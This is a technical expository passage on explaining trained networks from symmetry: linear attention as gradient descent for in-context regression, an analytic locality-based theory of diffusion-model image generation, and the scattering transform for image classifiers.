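A transformer processes its prompt as a series of tokens. Here each token is one pair, and the last token holds x_new with a zero in place of the missing answer. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every key and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values. Standard attention first applies softmax to the dot products, which is also how a classifier's scores are turned into probabilities. Linear attention leaves softmax out.

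von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how to set the weights of a linear attention layer so that it performs one step of gradient descent. Suppose someone wants to estimate w from the pairs and starts with a guess of zero. The loss is half the average squared error on the pairs, and it falls fastest in the direction

h = (1/n) Σ x_i y_i.

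A step of size c changes the guess from zero to c h. The prediction for the new input is then

c h·x_new = (c/n) Σ y_i (x_i·x_new).

Linear attention computes the right-hand side if x_i is the key, y_i the value and x_new the query, with c/n as a constant factor. The layer never explicitly computes an estimate of w, but its prediction is the same as if it had.

In the example above, h = (1.5, 0.5), so a step of size 1 predicts 0.5 for the input (0, 1), but the right answer is −1. The estimate is poor because the two example inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are not orthogonal. If they had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), with answers 2 and −1, h would have been (1, −0.5), and a step of size 2 would have given w exactly.

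### Deriving the layer from symmetry

The same layer follows from symmetry, without any mention of gradient descent. The prediction of a linear attention layer with arbitrary weights is a sum of terms, each containing no y, one y or a product of two. If w and −w are equally likely, changing the sign of w gives an equally likely prompt in which every y and the right answer change sign. Terms with no y or two y's don't change sign, so they only add to the expected squared error. The best layer leaves them out, and its prediction has the form

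x_new · M h,

where M is a d by d matrix.

Suppose that rotating or reflecting the data doesn't change their distribution. Rotating w and all the inputs together leaves every y unchanged, so a rotated version of M must have the same expected loss as M. Because the prediction depends linearly on M, averaging M over the group, as described at the start, can't raise the expected squared error. Averaging over all rotations and reflections leaves a multiple of the identity matrix, M = cI. For d = 10, this reduces the number of weights in M from 100 to one.

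The best value of c depends on the data. If every entry of w and of the inputs comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

d (1 − 2c + c² (n + d + 1)/n).

It is lowest at c = n/(n + d + 1), where it equals d(d + 1)/(n + d + 1). For d = 10, always predicting zero has an error of 10, and the layer does as follows:

| Pairs in the prompt | Best c | Expected squared error |
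|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 5.24 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 3.55 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With 20 pairs, a full step of c = 1 would give an error of 5.5. The best step is shorter because random overlaps between the inputs make h an unreliable estimate of w, especially when there are few pairs. The 20 pairs give more than enough exact equations to solve for the 10 unknowns, so the best step's error of 3.55 comes from the limits of a single linear attention layer.

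Several theorems confirm this result. Huang, Wang and Lee prove the formula for c in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), for a version of the task where the network must output w itself. They credit *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) with the corresponding result for predicting the answer. Neither result guarantees that training will find the best weights. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training finds them from suitable starting weights, for an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

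### Comparison with a trained layer

von Oswald and colleagues mostly used prompts with 10 pairs and inputs of 10 numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These inputs fill a cube, which most rotations change. But swapping coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the cube unchanged, and averaging M over those changes alone also gives a multiple of the identity. The value of c is different, because the formula above assumes normal distributions. The same calculation for the cube gives a c of about 1.52 and an error of about 1.65, against 3.33 for always predicting zero.

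von Oswald and colleagues set the step size of their built layer by searching for the value with the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks. They then compared it with a layer trained by gradient descent, on another 10,000 tasks. The two layers had the same loss, so the loss gap was essentially zero, and their individual predictions were very close. The researchers also measured how sensitive each prediction was to small changes in x_new. The prediction is linear in x_new, so these sensitivities amount to the layer's hidden estimate of w. The estimates from the two layers were almost perfectly aligned.

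They also compared the weights. As with ReLU units, scaling one part of the layer up and another down can leave its output unchanged, so the trained weights could differ from the built ones by a scaling factor. After the researchers corrected for this factor, the trained weights matched the built ones. A third layer, with weights halfway between the built and trained ones, also had the same loss.

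The match held outside the training conditions. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, both layers became worse by the same amount. Applying either layer repeatedly made the predictions diverge quickly, because both had learned a step size meant for a single step. When each update was scaled down to 75% of its size, both layers reduced the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

The built layer matches the trained one in loss, outputs and weights, and the builder had only one number to tune. This is strong evidence about how the trained layer computes its predictions. It is weaker evidence that "gradient descent" is the right name for the computation, because symmetry leaves the layer only one good option, which happens to equal a gradient step from zero. von Oswald and colleagues point out that a single layer can also be described as kernel smoothing, which predicts by adding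 up known answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. The two descriptions give the same formula for one layer, but they suggest different things about what a deeper network would do.

### More layers

If each layer performs one step of gradient descent, a network with two layers should perform two. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that applies the same linear attention layer twice and found that it reached a lower loss than two steps of gradient descent. Plain gradient descent was therefore an incomplete explanation of the trained network.

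The revised explanation, called GD++, changes the inputs as well as the answers. Each step replaces each input x_j with (I − γXXᵀ)x_j, where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt and γ is one more number to tune. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. For example, if XXᵀ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, setting γ to 0.5 changes them to 0.25 and about 0.19. Gradient descent converges faster when the eigenvalues are closer together, because one step size then suits every direction.

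GD++ matched the two-layer network's loss and predictions, and averaging its weights with the trained ones again produced a working network. Rotational symmetry permits GD++'s change to the inputs, because rotating the original inputs rotates the changed inputs in the same way. Symmetry determined all but one number in the one-layer case, but it allows different algorithms when there are two layers, so the builder needs other evidence to choose between them.

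For a network with five separate layers, the researchers tuned a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The built and trained networks' predictions again aligned almost perfectly, and the loss was close to zero. But averaging their weights now raised the loss, and the built network matched the trained one less closely on inputs very different from those in training. The researchers suspect that their correction for rescaled weights was too simple for separate layers, which can rescale one another in more ways. Without a better correction, the five-layer results are mainly evidence that the two networks produce similar outputs.

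Standard transformers also use softmax, and a single layer with softmax did not match gradient descent. Softmax is based on the exponential function, which is close to 1 + z for small z, and the 1 adds an unwanted constant to each attention weight. Two attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, can cancel this constant by subtraction. von Oswald and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the trained weights of a two-head layer, which followed gradient descent much more closely than one head did but still had a somewhat higher loss. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) studies softmax attention for classification and proposes that transformers may learn to classify through kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product between inputs with another measure of similarity.

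The construction also assumes that each x is in the same token as its y. In another experiment, the researchers put the x's and y's in alternating tokens and trained a network with two layers. Its loss matched that of one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before the loss dropped, the first layer's output for each token became sensitive to the next token. This suggests that the first layer copies each y into the same token as its x and the second layer performs the gradient step.

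### Data without rotational symmetry

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out what the best single layer does when inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The prediction still has the form x_new · M h, but M is no longer a multiple of the identity. If λ_i is the variance of the inputs along the i-th of their main axes, M multiplies that component of h by

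1 / ((n + 1)λ_i/n + (λ_1 + … + λ_d)/n).

This is a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size for each direction. With many pairs, the multiplier is close to 1/λ_i, which undoes the stretching of the data. With few pairs, the second term in the denominator makes the steps shorter. If all the variances are 1, the multiplier equals n/(n + d + 1), as before.

The data still have some symmetry, because flipping the inputs along any main axis leaves their distribution unchanged. Averaging M over these flips removes every entry that mixes two axes and leaves one number per axis.

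Suppose d = 2, n = 20 and the variances are 4 and 1. The best multipliers are about 0.22 and 0.77, with an expected squared error of 0.64. A builder who wrongly assumed full rotational symmetry would use one multiplier for both axes, and the best single value is about 0.23, with an error of 1.01. Always predicting zero has an error of 5, so the network with the wrong symmetry achieves about 91% of the best layer's improvement. Its second multiplier is less than a third of what it should be, but the loss depends mostly on the direction with the larger variance, where 0.23 is close to the best value. The 91% could therefore be mistaken for support for the explanation.

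For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues looked for critical points, which are settings of the weights where the loss has zero slope. They proved that at one kind of critical point, each layer performs a preconditioned gradient step, and that at another, the network performs GD++ when the data have rotational symmetry. In experiments with three-layer networks, the trained weights had the predicted structure and the loss was close to zero. The researchers take this as a sign that these critical points may be the best possible settings, but they haven't proved it.

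### When averaging fails

Rotational symmetry in the data doesn't always mean that the best matrix is a multiple of the identity. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, studied networks that apply one linear attention layer repeatedly, as in von Oswald and colleagues' two-layer experiment, but restricted the layer to updating the answers and not the inputs. A matrix A determines the step. After L repetitions, the expected loss is the average squared norm of

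(I − AᵀXXᵀ/n)^L.

Rotating or reflecting A leaves this loss unchanged, as it did for M. But Ott proved that with two repetitions and inputs of two numbers, the best A is not a multiple of the identity if the prompt has 15 or more pairs. It also turns each gradient step slightly to one side. He found the same effect in numerical experiments on larger cases.

The averaging argument works only if the loss is bowl-shaped, so that the midpoint between two equally good matrices is at least as good as they are. With one layer, the loss is a bowl in M. With two repetitions, A is multiplied by itself, so the loss can have several separate low points and the argument fails. If a matrix that turns the step clockwise is best, its mirror image, which turns the step anticlockwise, is equally good. Averaging them cancels the turn and gives a worse matrix. The set of best solutions has the full symmetry,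 but no single solution does, and training finds only one.

A builder who assumed that A = cI would therefore find a positive loss gap even if the trained network were perfect and the data were exactly symmetric. Adding mirror images to the list of permitted networks would help only if the builder also stopped requiring each network to be symmetric on its own.

### Predicting the next item in a sequence

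Training on regression prompts rewards in-context learning directly, whereas language models are trained to predict the next token. To get closer to language-model training, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. In the simplest sequences, each sequence has its own fixed matrix, which turns each item s_t into the next item, s_(t+1). Each pair of neighbouring items is therefore an example of what the matrix does.

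The constructed linear attention layer estimates the matrix with one gradient step and uses it to predict the next item. The only values to set are the step size and an initial guess at the matrix. The layer needs tokens that contain both the current item and the previous one, but the trained networks received only one item per token. If those networks use a similar method, an early layer should combine neighbouring items.

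The researchers tested this with probes, simple linear functions trained to recover a quantity from a network's activations. In a transformer with seven attention layers, a probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Its error rose quickly for items further back, as expected if the layer combines only neighbours. When the transformer saw only part of each item, so that looking one step back no longer gave enough information, the probe could recover items from several steps back. These results support a detail of the mechanism that the researchers could not have tested by comparing losses, although a network doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can recover.

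Stacking these layers does not simply add steps of gradient descent, because each token in a sequence model can use only the tokens before it, so early tokens are updated from fewer examples than later ones. von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed a different method for deeper networks. Most layers gradually even out the inputs, and a single gradient step at the end then gives nearly the least-squares solution, the matrix with the smallest total squared error on the sequence so far.

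They also designed a new kind of attention layer, the mesa-layer, which calculates a least-squares solution directly. An exact solution would take infinitely many of their linear attention layers. A compact network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer gave probe results similar to those of the seven-layer transformer. This network is partly built, because the design fixes the algorithm in its second layer, but gradient descent still sets the weights that determine what the algorithm works on.

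### Weights in pretrained language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) argues that hand-constructed weights like these do not resemble the weights of real language models. At the size of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The weights of GPT-J, another language model, kept changing during training while its ability to learn from examples stayed about the same, so that ability can't depend on one exact set of weights.

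These findings are evidence against a literal copy of the construction, but not necessarily against its algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match. Many different matrices have the same product. A model could also store its inputs in rotated coordinates, which would fill the matrices with non-zero entries without changing the computation. A fairer comparison would first look for coordinates in which the model's weights are simple.

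Another objection is that the construction contains the factor 1/n, so its weights depend on the number of pairs in the prompt. In the earlier example, if someone sets the weights for 20 pairs and then supplies 40, the sum in the prediction has twice as many terms. The step is then twice as long, and the error rises from 3.55 to 5.42, while the best layer for 40 pairs would have an error of 2.16. Ahn and colleagues and Huang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by making the layer divide by n. Softmax does something similar, because its attention weights always add up to 1.

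Shen and colleagues also found that LLaMA-7B's answers depend on the order of the examples, whereas a gradient step on the whole set doesn't. The answers were more sensitive to order than two forms of gradient descent that can be affected by it. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. It is weaker evidence against a version with several layers in which each token can use only earlier tokens, since the order then affects how many examples are available to each token.

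In a further test, they gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a task, either in the prompt or as training data for gradient descent on its weights. The two methods produced different accuracies and different rankings of likely next words. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the rankings less than switching to gradient descent did. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, gradient descent reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

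Those gradient steps changed either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer. The proposed mechanism instead updates a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every possible location for it. Their results show that in-context learning differs from ordinary training on the same examples, but not whether some part of the model performs gradient steps internally. Von Oswald and colleagues had expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) also questions whether plain self-attention is suitable for in-context learning in general tasks.

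### Several steps through chain of thought

A network with one layer can take more than one step if it writes down intermediate results, as language models do in chain-of-thought reasoning before giving a final answer. Huang and colleagues studied a regression version with d = 10 and n = 20. The network outputs an estimate of w, then reads it along with the original pairs and outputs a better one, and so on.

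They trained it to predict each next estimate in sequences produced by real gradient descent with a step size of 0.4, and to output the true w at the end. The weights started at random values, and almost all of them went to zero. The rest formed the pattern the researchers had derived for a gradient step. Without intermediate steps, the best possible loss is about 1.77, which is half of the 3.55 calculated earlier because their loss includes a factor of one half. With ten steps, the loss came close to zero, and it kept falling as they increased the number of steps to 40.

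The extra steps help because the examples cover some directions better than others. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error in a direction where the inputs in the prompt have an average squared size of 1, but only 4% where the average is 0.1.

The training data contained the steps of gradient descent, so the experiment shows that training finds a clean implementation when the steps are available, not that a network would discover the algorithm without help. Training could still have failed, because a network can learn to predict each step from a correct previous one and then go wrong when it has to continue from its own slightly wrong estimates. Huang and colleagues prove that these errors stay under control if there are enough pairs. Their proof also covers prompts whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others, within limits, and runs with more steps than the network saw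 in training.

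## Image generators derived from locality and translation symmetry

For linear regression, symmetry reduced the best attention layer to a single free number. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) took a similar approach to image generators. They derived a function from two properties of convolutional networks, locality and translation symmetry, without training any weights. Starting from the same random noise, the function often produces nearly the same new image as a trained network.

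### How diffusion models generate images

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image remains. To train one, researchers add noise to ordinary images. If u is an image, written as a list of pixel values, a noisy version of it is

y = √α u + √(1 − α) η,

where η is random noise with a variance of 1 at each pixel. The number α sets the noise level, from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. The network receives y and the noise level, and gradient descent trains it to predict η with the smallest possible squared error.

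A network that predicts the noise also estimates the score, the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would raise its probability fastest. Let D(y) be the best guess at the clean image, meaning the average of all the images that y could have come from, weighted by their probabilities. The score is then

(√α D(y) − y) / (1 − α).

To generate an image, the model takes a small step along the score, estimates the score again at a slightly lower noise level, and repeats. Kamb and Ganguli used a version that adds no further randomness, so the starting noise determines the final image.

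### Why the exact score can only copy

A training set contains a finite number of images u_1, u_2 and so on, so the best guess has an exact formula:

D(y) = Σ w_i u_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖y − √α u_i‖² / (2(1 − α))).

The weights add up to 1, and w_i is the probability that y is a noisy version of u_i.

Suppose the training set contains only an all-black image, with every pixel at −1, and an all-white image, with every pixel at 1. For a given α, the probability that a noisy image came from the white image depends only on the sum of its pixels. If the sum is 1, the probability is 75% at α = 0.2 and 94% at α = 0.5. Following the score makes the pixels slightly whiter, which raises the sum and makes the white image even more likely. The process ends at the white image. With a larger training set, the same feedback leads to one of the training images.

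A network that reached the lowest possible training loss would therefore only reproduce its training set. Diffusion models sometimes copy training images, but they usually generate new ones, so they can't have learned the exact score. Kamb and Ganguli looked for constraints that would prevent a network from learning it.

### The best score under two constraints

The derivation starts from two properties of convolutional networks. Locality means that the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the input around that pixel. Translation equivariance, which convolution builds in, means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The derived score estimate has the smallest squared error among all functions with both properties.

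Because of locality, the function has to guess a pixel's clean value from its patch alone, so it compares that patch with training patches instead of comparing whole images. Because of equivariance, it has to follow the same rule at every position, so the matching training patch could come from anywhere in any training image. Let y(q) be the noisy pixel at position q and Y_q the noisy patch centred on it. The estimated score at q is

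Σ w_p (√α p_0 − y(q)) / (1 − α), with w_p proportional to exp(−‖Y_q − √α p‖² / (2(1 − α))).

The sum runs over every patch p of the right size in the training set, p_0 is the patch's central pixel, and the weights again add up to 1. Each term pulls the noisy pixel towards the centre of one training patch, and the patches that look most like the pixel's surroundings pull hardest. Kamb and Ganguli call this the equivariant local score, or ELS. They also derived versions with only one constraint or none:

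| Constraints | Where a noisy pixel could have come from | What the process generates |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact score) | Any whole training image | Copies of training images |
| Equivariance | Any whole training image, shifted by any amount | Shifted copies |
| Locality (local score, LS) | A training patch at the same position | Mosaics of patches that keep their positions |
| Both (ELS) | A training patch at any position | Mosaics of patches in any position |

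Kamb and Ganguli proved that for symmetry groups such as rotations and shifts, the best equivariant score is the exact score of a training set enlarged with every transformed copy of its images. Symmetry alone therefore produces almost nothing beyond these copies. New images come from locality, which lets distant pixels move towards different training images.

With the black and white training set, mosaics form because the noise may happen to be closer to white in one region and closer to black in another, so the regions develop differently. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles, every final pixel equals the centre of the training patch that most resembles the patch around that pixel. Here, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels, this means each pixel must have the majority colour of its own patch. A black stripe two pixels wide meets this condition because six of the nine pixels in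 the patch around each black pixel are black. A stripe one pixel wide doesn't, because only three would be. The generator can therefore produce an enormous number of new images from two training images, though not every possible pattern.

### What happens at the border

A convolutional network needs values for the parts of a patch that extend past the edge of the image. Most networks use zeros, called zero-padding, which breaks the translation symmetry. A noisy pixel is almost never exactly zero, so a row of zeros reveals how far a patch is from the border.

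Kamb and Ganguli changed the formula to account for the image's edges. A patch that overlaps an edge can only come from training patches with the same overlap. Those training patches can be anywhere along that edge, unless the patch overlaps a corner, in which case they must be from exactly the same position.

The size of the effect depends on the patch size. In a 32 by 32 image, a 3 by 3 patch fits entirely inside the image when centered on any of 900 of the 1,024 pixels. A 17 by 17 patch fits at only 256, so for the other three-quarters of the pixels, the patch crosses the image's edge and contains some information about the pixel's position.

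Some networks instead use circular padding, which joins opposite edges and makes the symmetry exact. When Kamb and Ganguli trained such a network on handwritten digits, it tended to generate textures of pen strokes rather than separate digits. The formula without border information did the same.

### Comparing single images

The researchers trained two kinds of convolutional network on four sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10), and celebrities' faces (CelebA). One, a ResNet, was a stack of eight layers in which each output pixel could depend on at most a 17 by 17 patch. The other, a U-Net, shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, and could use the whole image. The researchers left out normalisation layers, a common component that could have carried information across the image.

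The theory doesn't determine the patch size, so the researchers measured it in each trained network. At each noise level, they compared the network's predictions with the formula's at several patch sizes and kept the size that typically matched best. The patches were large at the start of generation and shrank to 3 by 3 for the last few steps.

They then gave the formula and the network the same 100 samples of starting noise and compared the final images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², a measure of agreement that equals 1 for a perfect match. The formula ran for 20 steps and the network for 150.

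| Images | Network | ELS | LS | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| MNIST | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| FashionMNIST | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| CelebA | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
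| MNIST | ResNet, circular padding | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet, circular padding | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The exact score is a useful baseline because it agrees with the networks to some extent even though it only copies training images. For the CIFAR10 ResNet, ELS closes about 91% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect match. For the FashionMNIST U-Net, ELS closes only 65% of the gap despite an r² of 0.93, because the baseline is already 0.80.

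The difference between ELS and LS measures how much translation symmetry adds. The symmetry adds the most for the MNIST network with circular padding, where LS reaches only 0.36. It adds little or nothing for the U-Nets with zero-padding, so those results mainly support locality.

On CelebA, LS predicts the U-Net better than ELS does. Kamb and Ganguli point out that the U-Net can use the whole image, including the border, to determine each pixel's position. This is useful for faces, because eyes and mouths appear in about the same place in every picture. Near the middle of the image, the ResNet's receptive field is too small to reach the border, and ELS predicts the ResNet better than LS does.

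When the networks also ran in 20 steps, agreement was lower in most cases. For networks with zero-padding and no attention, the median r² of each network's best formula was between 0.81 and 0.94, instead of between 0.89 and 0.96. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for this.

Fitting the patch sizes to the network helps the theory somewhat, but it sets only one number per noise level. A CIFAR10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so fitting those few patch sizes could hardly produce the right values in 100 different images.

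Comparing images generated from the same noise gives much stronger evidence than equal average losses would have, because it shows whether the formula and the network produce the same picture when many different ones would be equally plausible. The exact score has the lowest possible training loss, yet it is the worst predictor in every row of the table. A researcher who compared only training losses could conclude that the networks copy their training images.

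The formula also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. According to the formula, this happens because the patches are less than about five pixels wide late in the process, so a patch can develop into part of a leg without any information about how many legs the rest of the image has.

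### Networks with attention

Many image generators include attention layers, which violate the locality assumption by letting every part of the image affect every other part. Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula on a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR10, reusing the patch sizes measured in their ResNet. Agreement fell to 0.77, but the formula still matched the network's output better than the exact score did on 95% of the images.

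Sometimes the network produced an incoherent image that closely matched the formula's. In other cases, it produced a recognisable object that looked little like the formula's image. Most often, the two images were clearly related, but the network had turned the mosaic into a more coherent object, for example by separating it from a smoother background. The theory does not explain how attention does this. In a 2026 talk, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb reported that the theory also predicts what more powerful diffusion models generate early in training.

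### Does locality come from the images?

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that the networks' locality comes from their training images, not from convolution. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a noisy pixel's neighbours help estimate its true value, while distant pixels add little.

They start from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that estimates each pixel as a fixed weighted sum of the noisy pixels. Its weights depend only on the noise level and on how the pixels in the training set vary together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the noise variance is also 1, the best estimate of one pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, the weights become 0.95 and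 0.04. The filter therefore relies on a smaller area as the noise decreases, as Kamb and Ganguli's networks did, although it contains no convolution.

Lukoianov and colleagues then measured how strongly each output pixel of a trained network responds to small changes in each input pixel. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer, whose attention layers cover the whole image, had similar patterns of sensitivity, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces, the patterns were spread out and varied with position. An output pixel near one eye, for instance, depended on input pixels near the other.

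Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they changed the images but kept the network's architecture the same. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR10 image, in one random colour per image, and trained a new U-Net. Because all the pixels of a W had the same added colour, even distant ones carried information about one another. The new network's sensitivity took the shape of a W at noise levels low enough for the letter to matter. Convolution evidently doesn't force a U-Net to be local when distant pixels are useful.

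They also built a new formula. For each pixel, it compares the noisy image with the training images at only those positions where the Wiener filter's weight is at least 2% of its largest. This removes the need to measure patch sizes in a trained network. Adding translation symmetry did not improve the match, so they left it out. They compared the formula with several others, including a patch-based model by Niedoba and colleagues, and reported the average r² over 128 images:

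| Model | CIFAR10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's theory scores 0.30 on CIFAR10 here, far below the 0.90 they reported for a U-Net, but numbers from the two studies can't safely be compared. The studies used different networks and numbers of steps, and one reports averages while the other reports medians. The r² here can also be negative, so it penalises errors in overall brightness or contrast. Kamb and Ganguli describe theirs as a correlation, which would ignore such errors.

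The last row shows how well a second network, trained from different random weights, predicts the first network's images. On MNIST the second network reaches 0.97 and the best formula reaches 0.49, so the formula leaves about half of what is predictable about the images unexplained.

### What the images can't explain

The statistics of the training images explain which pixels a network uses, but not why it fails to learn the exact score, which depends on the same images and would lead the network to copy them. The Wiener filter avoids copying because it can only compute weighted sums of pixels. This is a constraint on the function, like locality in Kamb and Ganguli's theory.

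The network's design can't be the whole explanation either. Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net could use the entire image, but it behaved as if it used 3 by 3 patches at the end of generation. They suggested that a network uses the largest patch for which its limited number of weights can still represent the score, but they had no way to predict patch sizes. Lukoianov and colleagues' method addresses this by calculating the relevant pixels from the data. In the October 2025 version of their abstract, they say that the architecture's main role is to capture patterns of locality that already exist in the data.

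*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) argues that networks can learn from relatively few images because their built-in biases suit the true distribution of images. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) proves that if a distribution has a certain compositional structure, its true score at each position depends on only a few inputs. A local network trained on such data would therefore be learning the true score. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) adds that training also matters, because the architecture determines which functions are possible and the training method selects one of them.

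Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, tested how much the architecture matters by training several U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generating images from the same noise. The U-Nets differed mainly in their number of pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network. More pooling layers let each output pixel depend on a larger area of the input.

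| U-Net | Generated faces |
|---|---|
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New and fairly realistic |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted |
| Fewer channels in each layer | Blurred |
| Circular padding | New, but features ignore their usual positions |

All five networks learned from the same image statistics, so those statistics can't explain the differences. The networks with fewer channels and with circular padding also had the same receptive field as the standard one, so each output pixel could depend on an equally large area. Levine and Weiss conclude that neither the data nor locality is a sufficient explanation, and that the network's design must suit the images.

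They also trained networks without convolution, in which every output pixel could depend on every input pixel. A network with 1,000 hidden units copied the training images, but networks with 500 and 100 hidden units generated new, less detailed images. A network that isn't local can therefore still avoid copying if it is too small to store the training set.

These experiments used few images, which makes copying easier, and Levine and Weiss judged the results by looking at samples instead of measuring them. The experiments also don't refute Kamb and Ganguli's formula, because nobody fitted patch sizes to these networks and compared the formula's images with theirs one by one. The theory already covers the change in padding. The network with fewer channels would be a harder test, since the number of channels can affect the formula's output only through the patch size.

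In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear denoiser on CelebA, used it to generate a new set of images, and trained a second linear denoiser on those. From the same noise, the two denoisers produced very similar pictures. A linear denoiser depends only on the average image and on how pixels vary together, and the two training sets shared these properties despite looking quite different. A close match between two generators therefore doesn't show that they learned from the same images.

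The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Kamb and Ganguli's constrained score, with locality calculated from the data, as the most accurate analytical model so far. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) also accepts the image-by-image agreement, but looks for a theory in which the training data enter through only a few numbers. Kamb and Ganguli's formula needs every training patch each time it estimates a score. A trained network has no list of patches to search, so its weights must produce a similar result in some other way, which the formula doesn't describe.

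## Image classifiers built from fixed filters and resampled weights

Kamb and Ganguli's formula for image generators has no layers or weights, but the mathematician Stéphane Mallat and his collaborators built working layered networks to explain image classifiers. They first replaced the filters a network normally learns with fixed ones chosen to suit the symmetries of images. In 2023 they also replaced most of the remaining trained weights with random numbers. In both cases they checked whether the new network labelled photographs about as accurately as a trained one.

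### The scattering transform

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog if the animal moves a few pixels or stretches slightly, but the pixel values can change completely. If a striped pattern moves by the width of one stripe, every black pixel turns white. The pattern averages to plain grey over all its positions, so a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels, can't detect it reliably.

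The Fourier transform solves part of this problem. It represents an image as a sum of waves that span the whole picture. As in modular addition, a shift changes each wave's phase, or position within a cycle, but not its strength. But even a slight stretch changes the strengths, because it changes the waves' frequencies. Stretching an image by 1% turns a wave with 100 cycles into one with about 99, which is a different wave in the transform.

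Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, used wavelets instead. A wavelet is a short wave that fades out within a small patch, and it responds to a range of frequencies, so a slight stretch has little effect on it. Their scattering transform has three steps:

1. Apply wavelets of several sizes and orientations at every position in the image.
2. Take the absolute value of each result.
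3. Average the absolute values over a neighbourhood.

Averaging removes detail, so the transform also applies a second set of wavelets to the absolute values and takes absolute values again before averaging. The second set can distinguish an even texture from a clumpy one. Training doesn't change any of these filters.

Taking the absolute value removes the effect of a shift. Each wavelet is a pair of filters, one a quarter of a cycle ahead of the other, and their two outputs are the coordinates of a point in the plane. The absolute value is the point's distance from the origin, and the phase is its angle. If the outputs are (3, 4), the absolute value is 5. Shifting the image by a quarter of a cycle rotates the point by 90 degrees, to (4, −3), and the absolute value is still 5. The pair of outputs is therefore equivariant to shifts, and its absolute value is invariant. Both properties are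 approximate for wavelets used in practice, and the error grows with the size of the shift.

The scattering transform gave state-of-the-art results on handwritten digits and textures. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) extended it to handle rotations as well as shifts. The transform did much worse on ImageNet.

### Adding learned operations

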